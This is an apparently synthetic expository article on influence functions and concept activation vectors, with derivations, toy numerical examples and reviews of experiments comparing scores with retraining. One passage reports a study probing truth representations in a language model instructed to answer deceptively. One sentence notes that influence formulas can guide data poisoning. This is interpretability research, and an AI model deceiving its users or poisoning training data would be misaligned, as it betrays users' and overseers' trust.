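# Influence Functions and Concept Activation Vectors: Tracing Model Outputs to Training Data and Human Concepts

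## What the two methods ask and the terms they use

Influence functions and concept activation vectors are methods for explaining the output of a trained neural network. An influence function traces the output back to individual training examples. A concept activation vector (CAV) relates the output to a concept, such as "striped", that a person has chosen and illustrated with examples. Most early work on these methods in machine learning used image classifiers and other fairly small models, but researchers now apply both to language models.

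When an image classifier correctly labels a new photograph as a fish, someone may want to know which training photographs were responsible. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) studied this question with a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They had trained its last layer on 900 photographs of each animal. Some of the most helpful training photographs were of dogs, even though the network represented those dogs quite differently from the test fish. Dog photographs can help because a two-way classifier learns a boundary between the classes, and photographs on either side help to fix where it runs.

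The other question, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, is whether the idea of stripes raises a network's score for "zebra". The network had no output for "striped", so they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, found a direction inside the network that separates the two sets, and measured whether a small step in that direction raised the zebra score.

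### The weight of one training example

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters* and written together as $\theta$. The *loss* $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on an example $z$. For a classifier, the loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training examples. It uses the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, to repeatedly adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.

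The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. A small change in the data can move the minimum a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly moves it where the loss curves steeply.

*Training data attribution* covers any method that scores training examples by how much they contributed to a given model behavior. The most direct way is *leave-one-out retraining*: train again without the example and measure the change. With thousands of examples that means thousands of training runs. An influence function estimates the answer from the one model already at hand. Write $\bar L(\theta)$ for the average loss over the training set. Give example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and the best parameters shift to

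$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\, \bar L(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \,\right].$$

Let $f$ be a number that grows as the network produces the output in question more strongly, for instance the log-probability of "fish". The *influence score* of $z$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as the extra weight starts to grow from zero:

$$\left.\frac{d f(\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}.$$

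A positive score means that the example supports the output, and a negative score means that the example works against it. Sign conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang differentiate the loss on the test photograph, so helpful examples get negative scores until they flip the sign. A closed-form formula gives the rate without retraining, by combining the gradients of $f$ and of the example's loss with the inverse of the Hessian.

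As a toy example, suppose the model is a single number, the loss on each example is half the squared distance to it, and the data are ten measurements that average 5, one of which is 14. The best parameter is the average, 5. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 14, it becomes $(5+14\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, whose derivative at zero is 9. Deleting the 14 amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/10$, so the influence estimate is a drop of 0.9, to 4.1. The remaining nine measurements average 4, so the true drop is 1. The estimate is slightly too small because the derivative doesn't account for the total weight falling from ten examples to nine.

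Statisticians first worked this out for much smaller models. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study how robust it is to small disturbances. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far a fitted regression moves when one data point is removed. In his example, American employment figures for 1947 to 1962, removing 1951 moved the fit most, although 1956 stood out more by the usual test for outliers. Koh and Liang took the formula for the derivative from Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

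Language models are trained in stages, so an influence analysis has to specify which stage's examples it covers. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, often prompts paired with the answers that the developers want. In *preference training*, a person or another model marks the better of two answers, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. An influence score is computed for the data and loss of one stage. If a habit comes from pretraining, scores over the fine-tuning data will still rank the fine-tuning examples, even though the habit did not come from them.

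### A step along a concept direction

A network computes in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, called its *activations* for that input. The activations can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A classifier computes one raw score for each class, the *logit*, which a last step converts into a probability. If we split a classifier at some layer, the part below turns a photograph into activations $a$, and the part above turns $a$ into a zebra logit $h(a)$.

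A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a property of the input. It predicts whether the property is present from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and training it doesn't change the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to find out what a network's intermediate layers contain. Kim and colleagues built on this by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of random ones. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the CAV, $v$, is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side.

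What remains is to see how the zebra logit responds. The *directional derivative* is the rate at which $h$ changes as the activations start to move along $v$:

$$\left.\frac{d\,h(a+t\,v)}{dt}\right|_{t=0} = \nabla h(a)\cdot v.$$

If the directional derivative for a zebra photograph is positive, a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra logit for that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive derivative.

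Both methods take a derivative of an output. For an influence function, the derivative is with respect to the weight of a training example, and for a CAV it is with respect to the length of a step in activation space. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that methods for attributing outputs to training data and to a model's internal parts share their techniques and differ mainly in perspective. That seems right for the mathematics of these two methods, but they differ in practice. Changing $\epsilon$ changes the parameters, so the calculation needs the Hessian to account for how the whole minimum would shift. The parameters stay fixed when $t$ changes, so one backward pass through the upper layers gives the gradient. The two derivatives can also be combined. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues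 (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use the activation along a concept direction as $f$, and so score training examples by their effect on the concept.

### From small changes to large ones

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. The changes people care about are larger, such as dropping a batch of bad data or making a concept plainly present or absent. Using the derivative to estimate their effects means extrapolating along a straight line. Koh and Liang acknowledge this about influence functions, and leave open how to estimate the effect of a group such as all the patients from one hospital.

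An influence score can be checked by retraining the model without the data and comparing the actual change with the estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, did this for five classification tasks with images, e-mail and sound, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set at a time. They used logistic regression on fixed features, a simple model for which retraining takes little compute and has a single right answer. Influence functions typically underestimated the change. On the dog and fish photographs, with 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples, the estimates became accurate only when a strong penalty held the parameters close to zero. As in the toy case, the error arises because removing examples changes the Hessian. In the toy case, the estimate for removing half of the measurements would be half the true shift. Rubinstein and Hopkins recompute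 the Hessian with each example left out, which removes most of the error in their experiments and gives exactly 4 in the toy case.

Influence functions can underestimate the effect of removing training examples and still rank those examples correctly. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), a later paper by the same two authors, notes that influence functions seem to capture the qualitative effect of dropping a data point but often miss its scale. This matters less for finding the most helpful photographs than for predicting the effect of cleaning a dataset. Deep networks add another difficulty, since two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that even the random seed can significantly affect an example's influence.

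To check a concept direction, researchers change the activations along it, run the rest of the network and observe the output. This takes far less computation than retraining, and it has revealed similar problems. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, trained a network to recognize cancer in images of lymph node tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous images, so that the network had reason to rely on contrast. They then altered the contrast of each test image by 3%, ranked the images by how the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with the one each score gave. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the directional derivative scored −0.09, which is no better than chance. The actual change in output after a step of fixed length along the same kind of direction scored 0.85. This does not refute the score of Kim and colleagues,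 which they meant for whole classes and not for single images, but it shows that the slope at the starting point can poorly predict the effect of even a change that a person would barely see.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, added increasing multiples of a concept direction to the activations of two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured the log-odds of an answer that expresses the concept against one that expresses its opposite. The log-odds changed roughly linearly for small multiples, but the curve bent and then flattened for larger ones. The models answered prompts most coherently when the multiple was near zero, and less coherently as it grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that large multiples push activations out of the region familiar from training. This explanation fits their curves well, though others might too. Whichever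 is right, an intervention strong enough to make the output incoherent is weak evidence about the concept.

### Detectable and used

A probe that reliably detects stripes shows that the activations contain information about stripes, but not that later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, mentions information "leftover" from earlier processing, which a probe can read but the rest of the network ignores. If a probe fails to detect stripes, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

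Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a single network they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. The network processes an image as a set of patches, each with its own activations. Using a technique called activation patching, they copied a patch's activations from one image into the same place in another and let the network finish its computation. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but copying such a patch did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse, but copying one shape's patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images had that shape in that place. The experiment used a small network, artificial images and only 20 image pairs, but one clear case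 is enough to show that decodability and causal influence do not always occur together.

The separation looks less clean in a language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer True or False deceptively. They broke the activations down into 16,384 learned directions, or features, and ranked them once by how closely each lines up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between True and False is to it. The top 200 of each list shared 22 features, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13% to 27% of the statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered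 True or False every time, so the flips were changes of answer rather than breakdowns. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The model therefore uses part of the probe's direction, but the probe's weights alone did not show which part.

Kim and colleagues' directional derivative goes further than probe accuracy because it depends on the upper layers. If those layers ignore the direction $v$, the derivative is zero. A nonzero derivative is less informative, because Pfau and colleagues observed that even random directions give nonzero sensitivities. Kim and colleagues also warn that a random set of pictures will still produce a CAV. A positive derivative for "striped" therefore means little until it is compared with the derivatives for meaningless directions.

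## Influence functions on small models

Koh and Liang ran most of their experiments on models small enough to retrain many times. Comparing influence scores with the results of retraining shows where the formula is accurate and where its errors come from. Their usual test case was *logistic regression*, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of the input's features into a probability.

### Deriving the formula

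Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters and $H$ the Hessian of the average loss $\bar L$ at $\hat\theta$. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of $\bar L$, that $\bar L$ has second derivatives, and that it is strictly convex, with upward curvature in every direction. These assumptions imply that the minimum is unique and that $H$ has an inverse.

With extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$, the gradient of the new objective must be zero at its minimum, $\theta_\epsilon$:

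$$\nabla \bar L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

In general this equation has no closed-form solution. But if $\epsilon$ is small, $\theta_\epsilon$ lies close to $\hat\theta$, where each gradient is roughly its value at $\hat\theta$ plus its rate of change times the distance moved. With $\Delta=\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$, the condition becomes

$$\nabla \bar L(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0.$$

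The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimizes $\bar L$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \approx -\left[H + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]^{-1}\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The matrix in brackets includes the curvature of $z$'s own loss. This curvature affects $\Delta$ only at order $\epsilon^2$, so it drops out of the derivative at $\epsilon=0$:

$$\left.\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

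The chain rule then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in any quantity that depends on them. For a test example, let $f=-L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)$, which for most classifiers is the log-probability of the correct label. The influence score of $z$ is then

$$\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by the score divided by $n$.

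### Four numbers

A model with a single parameter $\theta$ is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$ on each number $z$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on an example is $\theta-z$ and the second derivative is 1, so $H=1$. For the 10, the gradient is $-6$, so extra weight on it moves $\theta$ upward at rate 6. Each example has weight $\tfrac14$, so removing the 10 should move $\theta$ by $-\tfrac14\times 6=-1.5$, to 2.5. Refitting without it gives exactly 2, the mean of the other three numbers.

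As with the ten measurements earlier, the estimate is too small because the derivation dropped the example's own curvature. Here that curvature is a quarter of the total, so dividing the estimate of 1.5 by the remaining $\tfrac34$ gives the true shift of 2. Keeping the dropped term gives one step of Newton's method, which fits a parabola to the loss and moves to its lowest point. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that a Newton step is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

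We can also get 2.5 by changing a label instead of deleting an example. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) show in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that, for squared error and logistic loss, the influence estimate for deleting an example equals the first-order effect of changing its label to the model's current prediction. If we change the 10 to 4, the current mean, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is exactly 2.5. The estimate in effect keeps a fourth measurement in the data, which still pulls the mean toward 4.

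If the test value is 1, the test loss at $\theta=4$ is 4.5 and its gradient is 3. The predicted change in test loss is $3\times(-1.5)=-4.5$. The true loss at $\theta=2$ is 0.5, a change of $-4.0$. The formula overestimates the improvement in the loss, even though it underestimates the parameter's shift, because it extends the slope at 4 in a straight line while the test loss flattens out as $\theta$ approaches 1. With the correct shift of $-2$, that slope would have predicted a change of $-6$, so the two errors partly offset each other in this example.

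For the examples that help, the errors add up instead:

| Example removed | Influence score | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +2.25 | +3.50 |
| 2 | 6 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 10 | −18 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The order is right in every row, even where the size is off by a third. The four scores sum to zero because the gradients of the training examples cancel at the minimum. A positive score is therefore relative to the other examples. The 3 supports a prediction near 1 only because the rest of the data, especially the 10, pulls the prediction away from 1.

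In linear regression, dividing the influence estimate by $1-h$ gives the exact shift from removing any single example, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. Here $h$ is the example's *leverage*, the rate at which the model's prediction for that example changes with its label. In the four-number case every leverage is $\tfrac14$, so every estimate is too small by the same factor of $\tfrac43$ and the ranking is still correct. In a real regression, leverage varies between examples, and an unusual example can have a leverage near 1, which makes its estimate far too small. Hu and colleagues construct a regression in which the highest-scored point is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most, because the formula underestimates the effect of a point with high leverage. This is a problem because unusual points are often the ones that people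 want an influence analysis to find.

### What makes a score large

Logistic regression shows the separate ingredients of a score. Let the labels $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $x$ be the list of features, and let $\sigma$ be the function that converts a weighted sum into a probability. The influence score becomes

$$y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\cdot\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\hat\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})\;\cdot\;\sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x)\;\cdot\;x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x.$$

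The factor $\sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the training example. It is close to 0 for examples the model fits well and close to 1 for examples it gets badly wrong, so it weights high-loss examples more heavily. The corresponding factor for the test example is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

The last factor compares the two inputs, but $H^{-1}$ changes how their similarity is measured. Moving the parameters in a direction in which many training examples vary would raise the loss on all of those examples, which limits how far one example can move the parameters. In a direction in which few examples vary, fewer losses would rise, so one example can move the parameters a long way. An example with an unusual combination of features therefore has more influence than its distance from the test example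 would suggest.

Koh and Liang checked that the loss factor and $H^{-1}$ both matter by leaving out each in turn. They trained a classifier to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and scored each training image's influence on one test image of a 7. Without the loss factor, many images that should have scored near zero scored high. Without $H^{-1}$, every 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so the product of two images can't be negative either. That pattern was wrong, since under the full formula many of the harmful images were themselves 7s, written in a way that made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

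*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) derives how the effects of removing single examples are distributed for linear models trained on Gaussian data, with about as many features as examples. On average, removing an example moved the parameters most when the example lay close to the boundary between the classes. This can be reconciled with the importance of high loss, because Cui's main setting has no labeling errors, so the hard examples are mostly the ones near the boundary. In messier data, a mislabeled image can lie far from the boundary on the wrong side and have a very high loss.

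Influence functions give more weight to training examples with high loss, which helps in finding faulty data but makes it harder to explain individual predictions. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) lists the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects. These lists could have included up to 50,000 different images but included only 4,869. On average, the network gave these images' labels a probability of just 0.51. The same odd or ambiguous images appeared repeatedly as explanations for quite different predictions.

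Barshan and colleagues suggest dividing a training example's influence score by the size of the example's effect on the whole model. The ordinary score multiplies the length of the parameter shift by how well its direction agrees with the test example, so the division leaves only the agreement. With one version of this correction, the lists contained 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. These images are more typical and probably more sensible to show to a user. But the corrected score no longer estimates what would happen if the example were removed. When Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the top example, removing the one picked by the ordinary score changed the model about ten times as much as removing the one picked by the corrected score.

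At the other extreme, an example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero and a score of zero, but the model can still depend on its label. For instance, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, so adding a 4 has no influence on it. If that 4 were recorded as 14 by mistake, the mean would jump to 6. Geertsema and Geertsema show that, for squared error and logistic loss, influence is the sensitivity of the prediction to the example's label, multiplied by the gap between the label and the model's prediction. They changed the labels of training sets with 2,000 to a million examples, refitted small networks and compared the results with both quantities. The label sensitivity predicted the changes almost perfectly, while influence did worse than a constant guess would have done. Influence scores measure the effect of changing an example's weight, and they are a poor guide to the effect of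 changing its label.

### Avoiding the inverse

Computing $H^{-1}$ directly takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters. The first term comes from summing the second derivatives over all the examples, and the second from inverting the resulting matrix. The largest logistic regression that Koh and Liang used had 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters, so it would take about four trillion operations, which a computer can manage. With a million parameters, the matrix would have a trillion entries.

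The score never needs the whole inverse, though. It needs only the vector

$$s = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta),$$

and with $s$ in hand, the score of any training example is the dot product of $s$ with that example's gradient. One difficult calculation per test example is enough for the entire training set.

Koh and Liang use *Hessian-vector products* to find $s$. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. A 1994 algorithm by Pearlmutter computes $Hv$ for one training example in about the time it takes to compute the gradient, without writing out the matrix $H$. They then need a way to use products with $H$ to compute a product with $H^{-1}$.

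The method of *conjugate gradients* treats this as a search for the minimum of

$$\tfrac12\, s^\top H s - v^\top s.$$

The gradient of this expression is $Hs-v$, which is zero exactly when $s=H^{-1}v$. The method picks each new search direction to preserve the progress made along earlier ones. It reaches the exact answer after $p$ steps and usually gets close much sooner, but every step needs a pass through all $n$ training examples.

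*Stochastic estimation* is cheaper because each step looks at a single random example. It builds up the answer by repeating

$$u_{j} = v + (I-H)\,u_{j-1}, \qquad u_0 = v.$$

If $H$ is the number 0.5 and $v$ is 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2, which is $1/0.5$. At each step, the method replaces $H$ with the second derivatives of the loss on one randomly drawn training example, which equal $H$ on average. The loss must first be scaled down so that no curvature exceeds 1, or the values can grow without limit. Koh and Liang repeat the procedure several times and average the results to reduce the noise.

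*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows that this recursion is equivalent, step for step, to stochastic gradient descent. It therefore has the usual problems of gradient descent, including the choice of a step size. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) found that even with a suitable step size, the estimate can be right on average while single runs fail to converge, unless each step uses a large enough batch of examples. They derive the necessary batch size from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and the sum of all its eigenvalues. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, they recommend modest settings of at least 100 images per step and 150 steps.

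Koh and Liang tested the formula and both solvers on logistic regression with all ten MNIST digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest scores in either direction, and retrained the model without each one in turn. With conjugate gradients, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones. Stochastic estimation was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps each, a total of 50,000 steps for 55,000 training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images. These are about the best conditions for the formula, because removing one image barely changes the data and the model has a single minimum.

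### Damping and unfinished training

Neural networks violate the assumptions of the derivation because their losses are not convex and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downward in some directions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives this as the main reason for replacing or adjusting the Hessian in practice. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score, and dividing by a curvature close to zero makes the contribution very large.

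Koh and Liang address this with *damping*. They add a positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue and invert $H+\lambda I$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.001 is multiplied by about 91 instead of 1,000, while a direction with curvature 1 is hardly affected. Klochkov and Liu describe damping as a penalty on distance from the trained parameters, which reduces how far the parameters move when an example gets extra weight. In the four-number case, where $H=1$, a damping of 1 would halve the predicted shift from 1.5 to 0.75.

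Damping therefore stabilizes the calculation but also changes the quantity being estimated. It has to exceed the size of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue to make all the eigenvalues positive. Hammoudeh and Lowd call damping hard to tune, since there is often no true value to compare the scores with, and the calculation can diverge if the damping is too small. A common alternative is to replace the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton Hessian*, a related matrix that never has negative eigenvalues, so any positive amount of damping makes it invertible.

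Stopping training early causes a separate problem. The gradient of the average loss is not yet zero, so more training would move the parameters even with unchanged data. Koh and Liang show in an appendix that this movement is approximately the same whichever example gets the extra weight. To a first approximation, it adds a constant and does not change how examples compare, provided that the parameters are close to a minimum.

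Koh and Liang (2017) tested influence functions on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which they trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. The network had not converged, and its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so they used a damping of 0.01. They then removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and trained for another 30,000 steps. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

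That is a strong result for a setting where the theory doesn't apply, but it has limits. Retraining started from the trained parameters rather than a new random start, so the test avoided the variation between training runs and measured only how the same network adjusts when one image is removed. The test also covered only the images with the largest scores, so it couldn't show whether the formula had missed other influential ones. Later work on deeper networks found much weaker agreement between the formula and retraining.

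Some losses don't have a second derivative everywhere. A *support vector machine* (SVM) is a classifier whose loss is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary and then rises in a straight line, with a sharp corner where the two parts meet. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it doesn't depend on how close an example is to the corner. On the 1s and 7s, influence scores computed directly from this loss considerably overestimated the effect of removing an image. When Koh and Liang rounded off the corner slightly for the influence calculation only, the correlation with retraining rose to 0.95. With a hundred times as much rounding, it was still 0.91. The trained model was the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the curvature that rounding added to the loss.

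### Three uses of the scores

Koh and Liang used the dog and fish photographs to compare two models that both classified a test fish correctly, so accuracy on that image could not distinguish them. One was the classifier whose last layer they had trained on top of Inception v3, a large image network, and the other was an SVM that compares images pixel by pixel. In the SVM, influence shrank as the pixel distance from the test image grew. Nearby fish mostly helped the classification and nearby dogs mostly hurt it, so the model behaved much like a search for similar pictures. In the Inception model, pixel distance mattered far less, and the two most helpful photographs shared the distinctive look of a clownfish with the test image. However, the comparison uses only one test image, and anyone who knew how the two models work would have predicted roughly this difference.

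The hospital experiment is a better test because Koh and Liang introduced the fault themselves. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients, described by 127 features, to predict whether a patient would soon return to hospital. The original data had 24 children under ten, three of whom returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the four children left in the training set had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

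The usual check for such a fault is to inspect the model's weights, but 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. The four children in the training set stood out in the influence scores for one misclassified child, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. As expected, the three who had returned to hospital had strongly negative scores and the one who had not had a strongly positive score. Few other patients had the feature, so the rest of the data barely constrained its weight, and $H^{-1}$ therefore magnified the four children's scores. A fault spread over thousands of ordinary patients would be harder to spot.

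The third experiment was about finding wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 e-mails marked as spam or not spam, then simulated a person who checks e-mails one at a time and corrects the flipped labels. They ordered the checks by each e-mail's influence on itself, $\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, which estimates how much worse the model would do on that e-mail if it had not trained on it. This score needs no clean test data. Over 40 repetitions, checking in this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking at random or starting with the highest-loss e-mails. The comparison with loss matters most because training already computes the loss, and sorting by it already finds many wrong labels.

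Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, ran a similar test with errors that all went in one direction, as biased annotators might produce. They relabeled 20% of the 9s in MNIST as 4s, trained a small convolutional network to tell the two digits apart, and scored each training image by its average effect on the test images the network got wrong. At one threshold they caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and flagged only 0.40% of the others. There were about 1,200 flipped images among nearly 12,000, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabeled. They kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, a very crude approximation, so finding wrong labels evidently doesn't require precise scores. But their method needs test images with trustworthy labels, unlike the self-influence scores used in the spam experiment. On chest X-rays with a larger network,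 the flipped images again tended to have higher scores.

The same formula also predicts how changing a training example would alter the model, so it can guide data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

### Removing a group

The simplest way to estimate the effect of removing a group is to add up its members' scores. This can fail because the effect of removing one member can depend on what else is in the data. In the example with four numbers, removing only the 3 raises the mean from 4 to 4.33, but removing it after the 10 lowers the mean from 2 to 1.5. A fixed score for the 3 can't capture this change of sign.

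In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found influence functions more accurate for groups of training examples than they had expected. They used logistic regression on the hospital, spam, dog and fish, and digit data, and on a fifth dataset about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They designed many of these to be difficult, such as clusters of similar examples or examples that all push a prediction the same way. The summed influence scores often differed greatly in size from the true effects, but they ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

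The true effect was usually larger than the estimate, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The same pattern appears in the table for the four numbers, where the formula underestimates the harm from removing the 1, the 2 or the 3 and overestimates the benefit of removing the 10.

Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the ranking held up so well, and they constructed artificial cases in which it fails. Hu and colleagues describe two ways it can fail in linear regression. First, the individual effects of duplicates understate their combined effect. If two identical examples each have a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one, because a single remaining copy still constrains the fit. Second, examples can cancel, so that removing two with large individual effects changes the prediction less than removing one of them. Correcting each score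 for leverage fixes neither problem, because both come from the interaction between examples.

A Newton step for the whole group takes these interactions into account. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved how much more accurate this is for logistic regression with Gaussian features and far more examples than parameters. When $k$ randomly chosen examples are removed from the training data of a model with $d$ parameters, and $d$ is much larger than $k$, the error of the influence estimate exceeds that of the Newton step by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d/k}$. However, the Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, whereas influence functions reuse the same one. To find the most influential group, Hu and colleagues favor a compromise in which they remove the example with the highest score, recompute the scores for the rest, and repeat. In their experiments, this did better than picking the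 whole group from a single list, including for classification and small neural networks, but it takes more computation.

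## Checking influence scores against retrained deep networks

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from a network with about 2,600 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether influence scores also agree with retraining in larger networks.

The first experiments used networks small enough to compute and invert the exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements. They left out one training flower at a time, continued training from the already trained parameters, and compared the changes in loss on one test flower with the influence estimates. Agreement was measured by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

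The rank correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97 with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the largest curvature of the loss rose. Stochastic estimation did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so it did not cause most of the error.

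Basu and colleagues then tested Koh and Liang's convolutional network, trained on a tenth of MNIST. For the 100 training images with the highest scores, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. Agreement was much weaker for training images at the 30th percentile of influence. Koh and Liang had tested only the highest-scoring images, for which the formula is most accurate.

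On the full MNIST set, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.87 in the small network to 0.51 in LeNet (44,000 parameters) and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. The pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where LeNet reached 0.69 and ResNet-50 0.36, but ResNet-18 reached 0.69 without weight decay and only 0.42 with it. Each figure comes from a single test image, so I would treat the broad decline with depth as a finding, but the differences between similar networks may be noise.

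Their largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They removed one photograph at a time and trained for two more *epochs*, or passes through the data. For both test images the correlation was below 0.15. But when they trained for two more epochs with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence about influence functions, because retraining did not give a reliable measurement to compare the scores with.

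### Five reasons for the mismatch

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accepted that influence scores match retraining poorly in deep networks and identified five separate sources of the difference.

- Starting point: many settings of the parameters fit the data about equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. The formula describes a small move from the trained parameters, while retraining from the beginning can end up somewhere else.
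- Staying near the old parameters: damping holds the parameters near their trained values, and ordinary retraining does not.
- Incomplete training: if training stopped early, further training changes the model even when the data stay the same.
- Linearization: the formula extends a derivative along a straight line.
- Solver: in large networks, the product with the inverse Hessian is itself an approximation.

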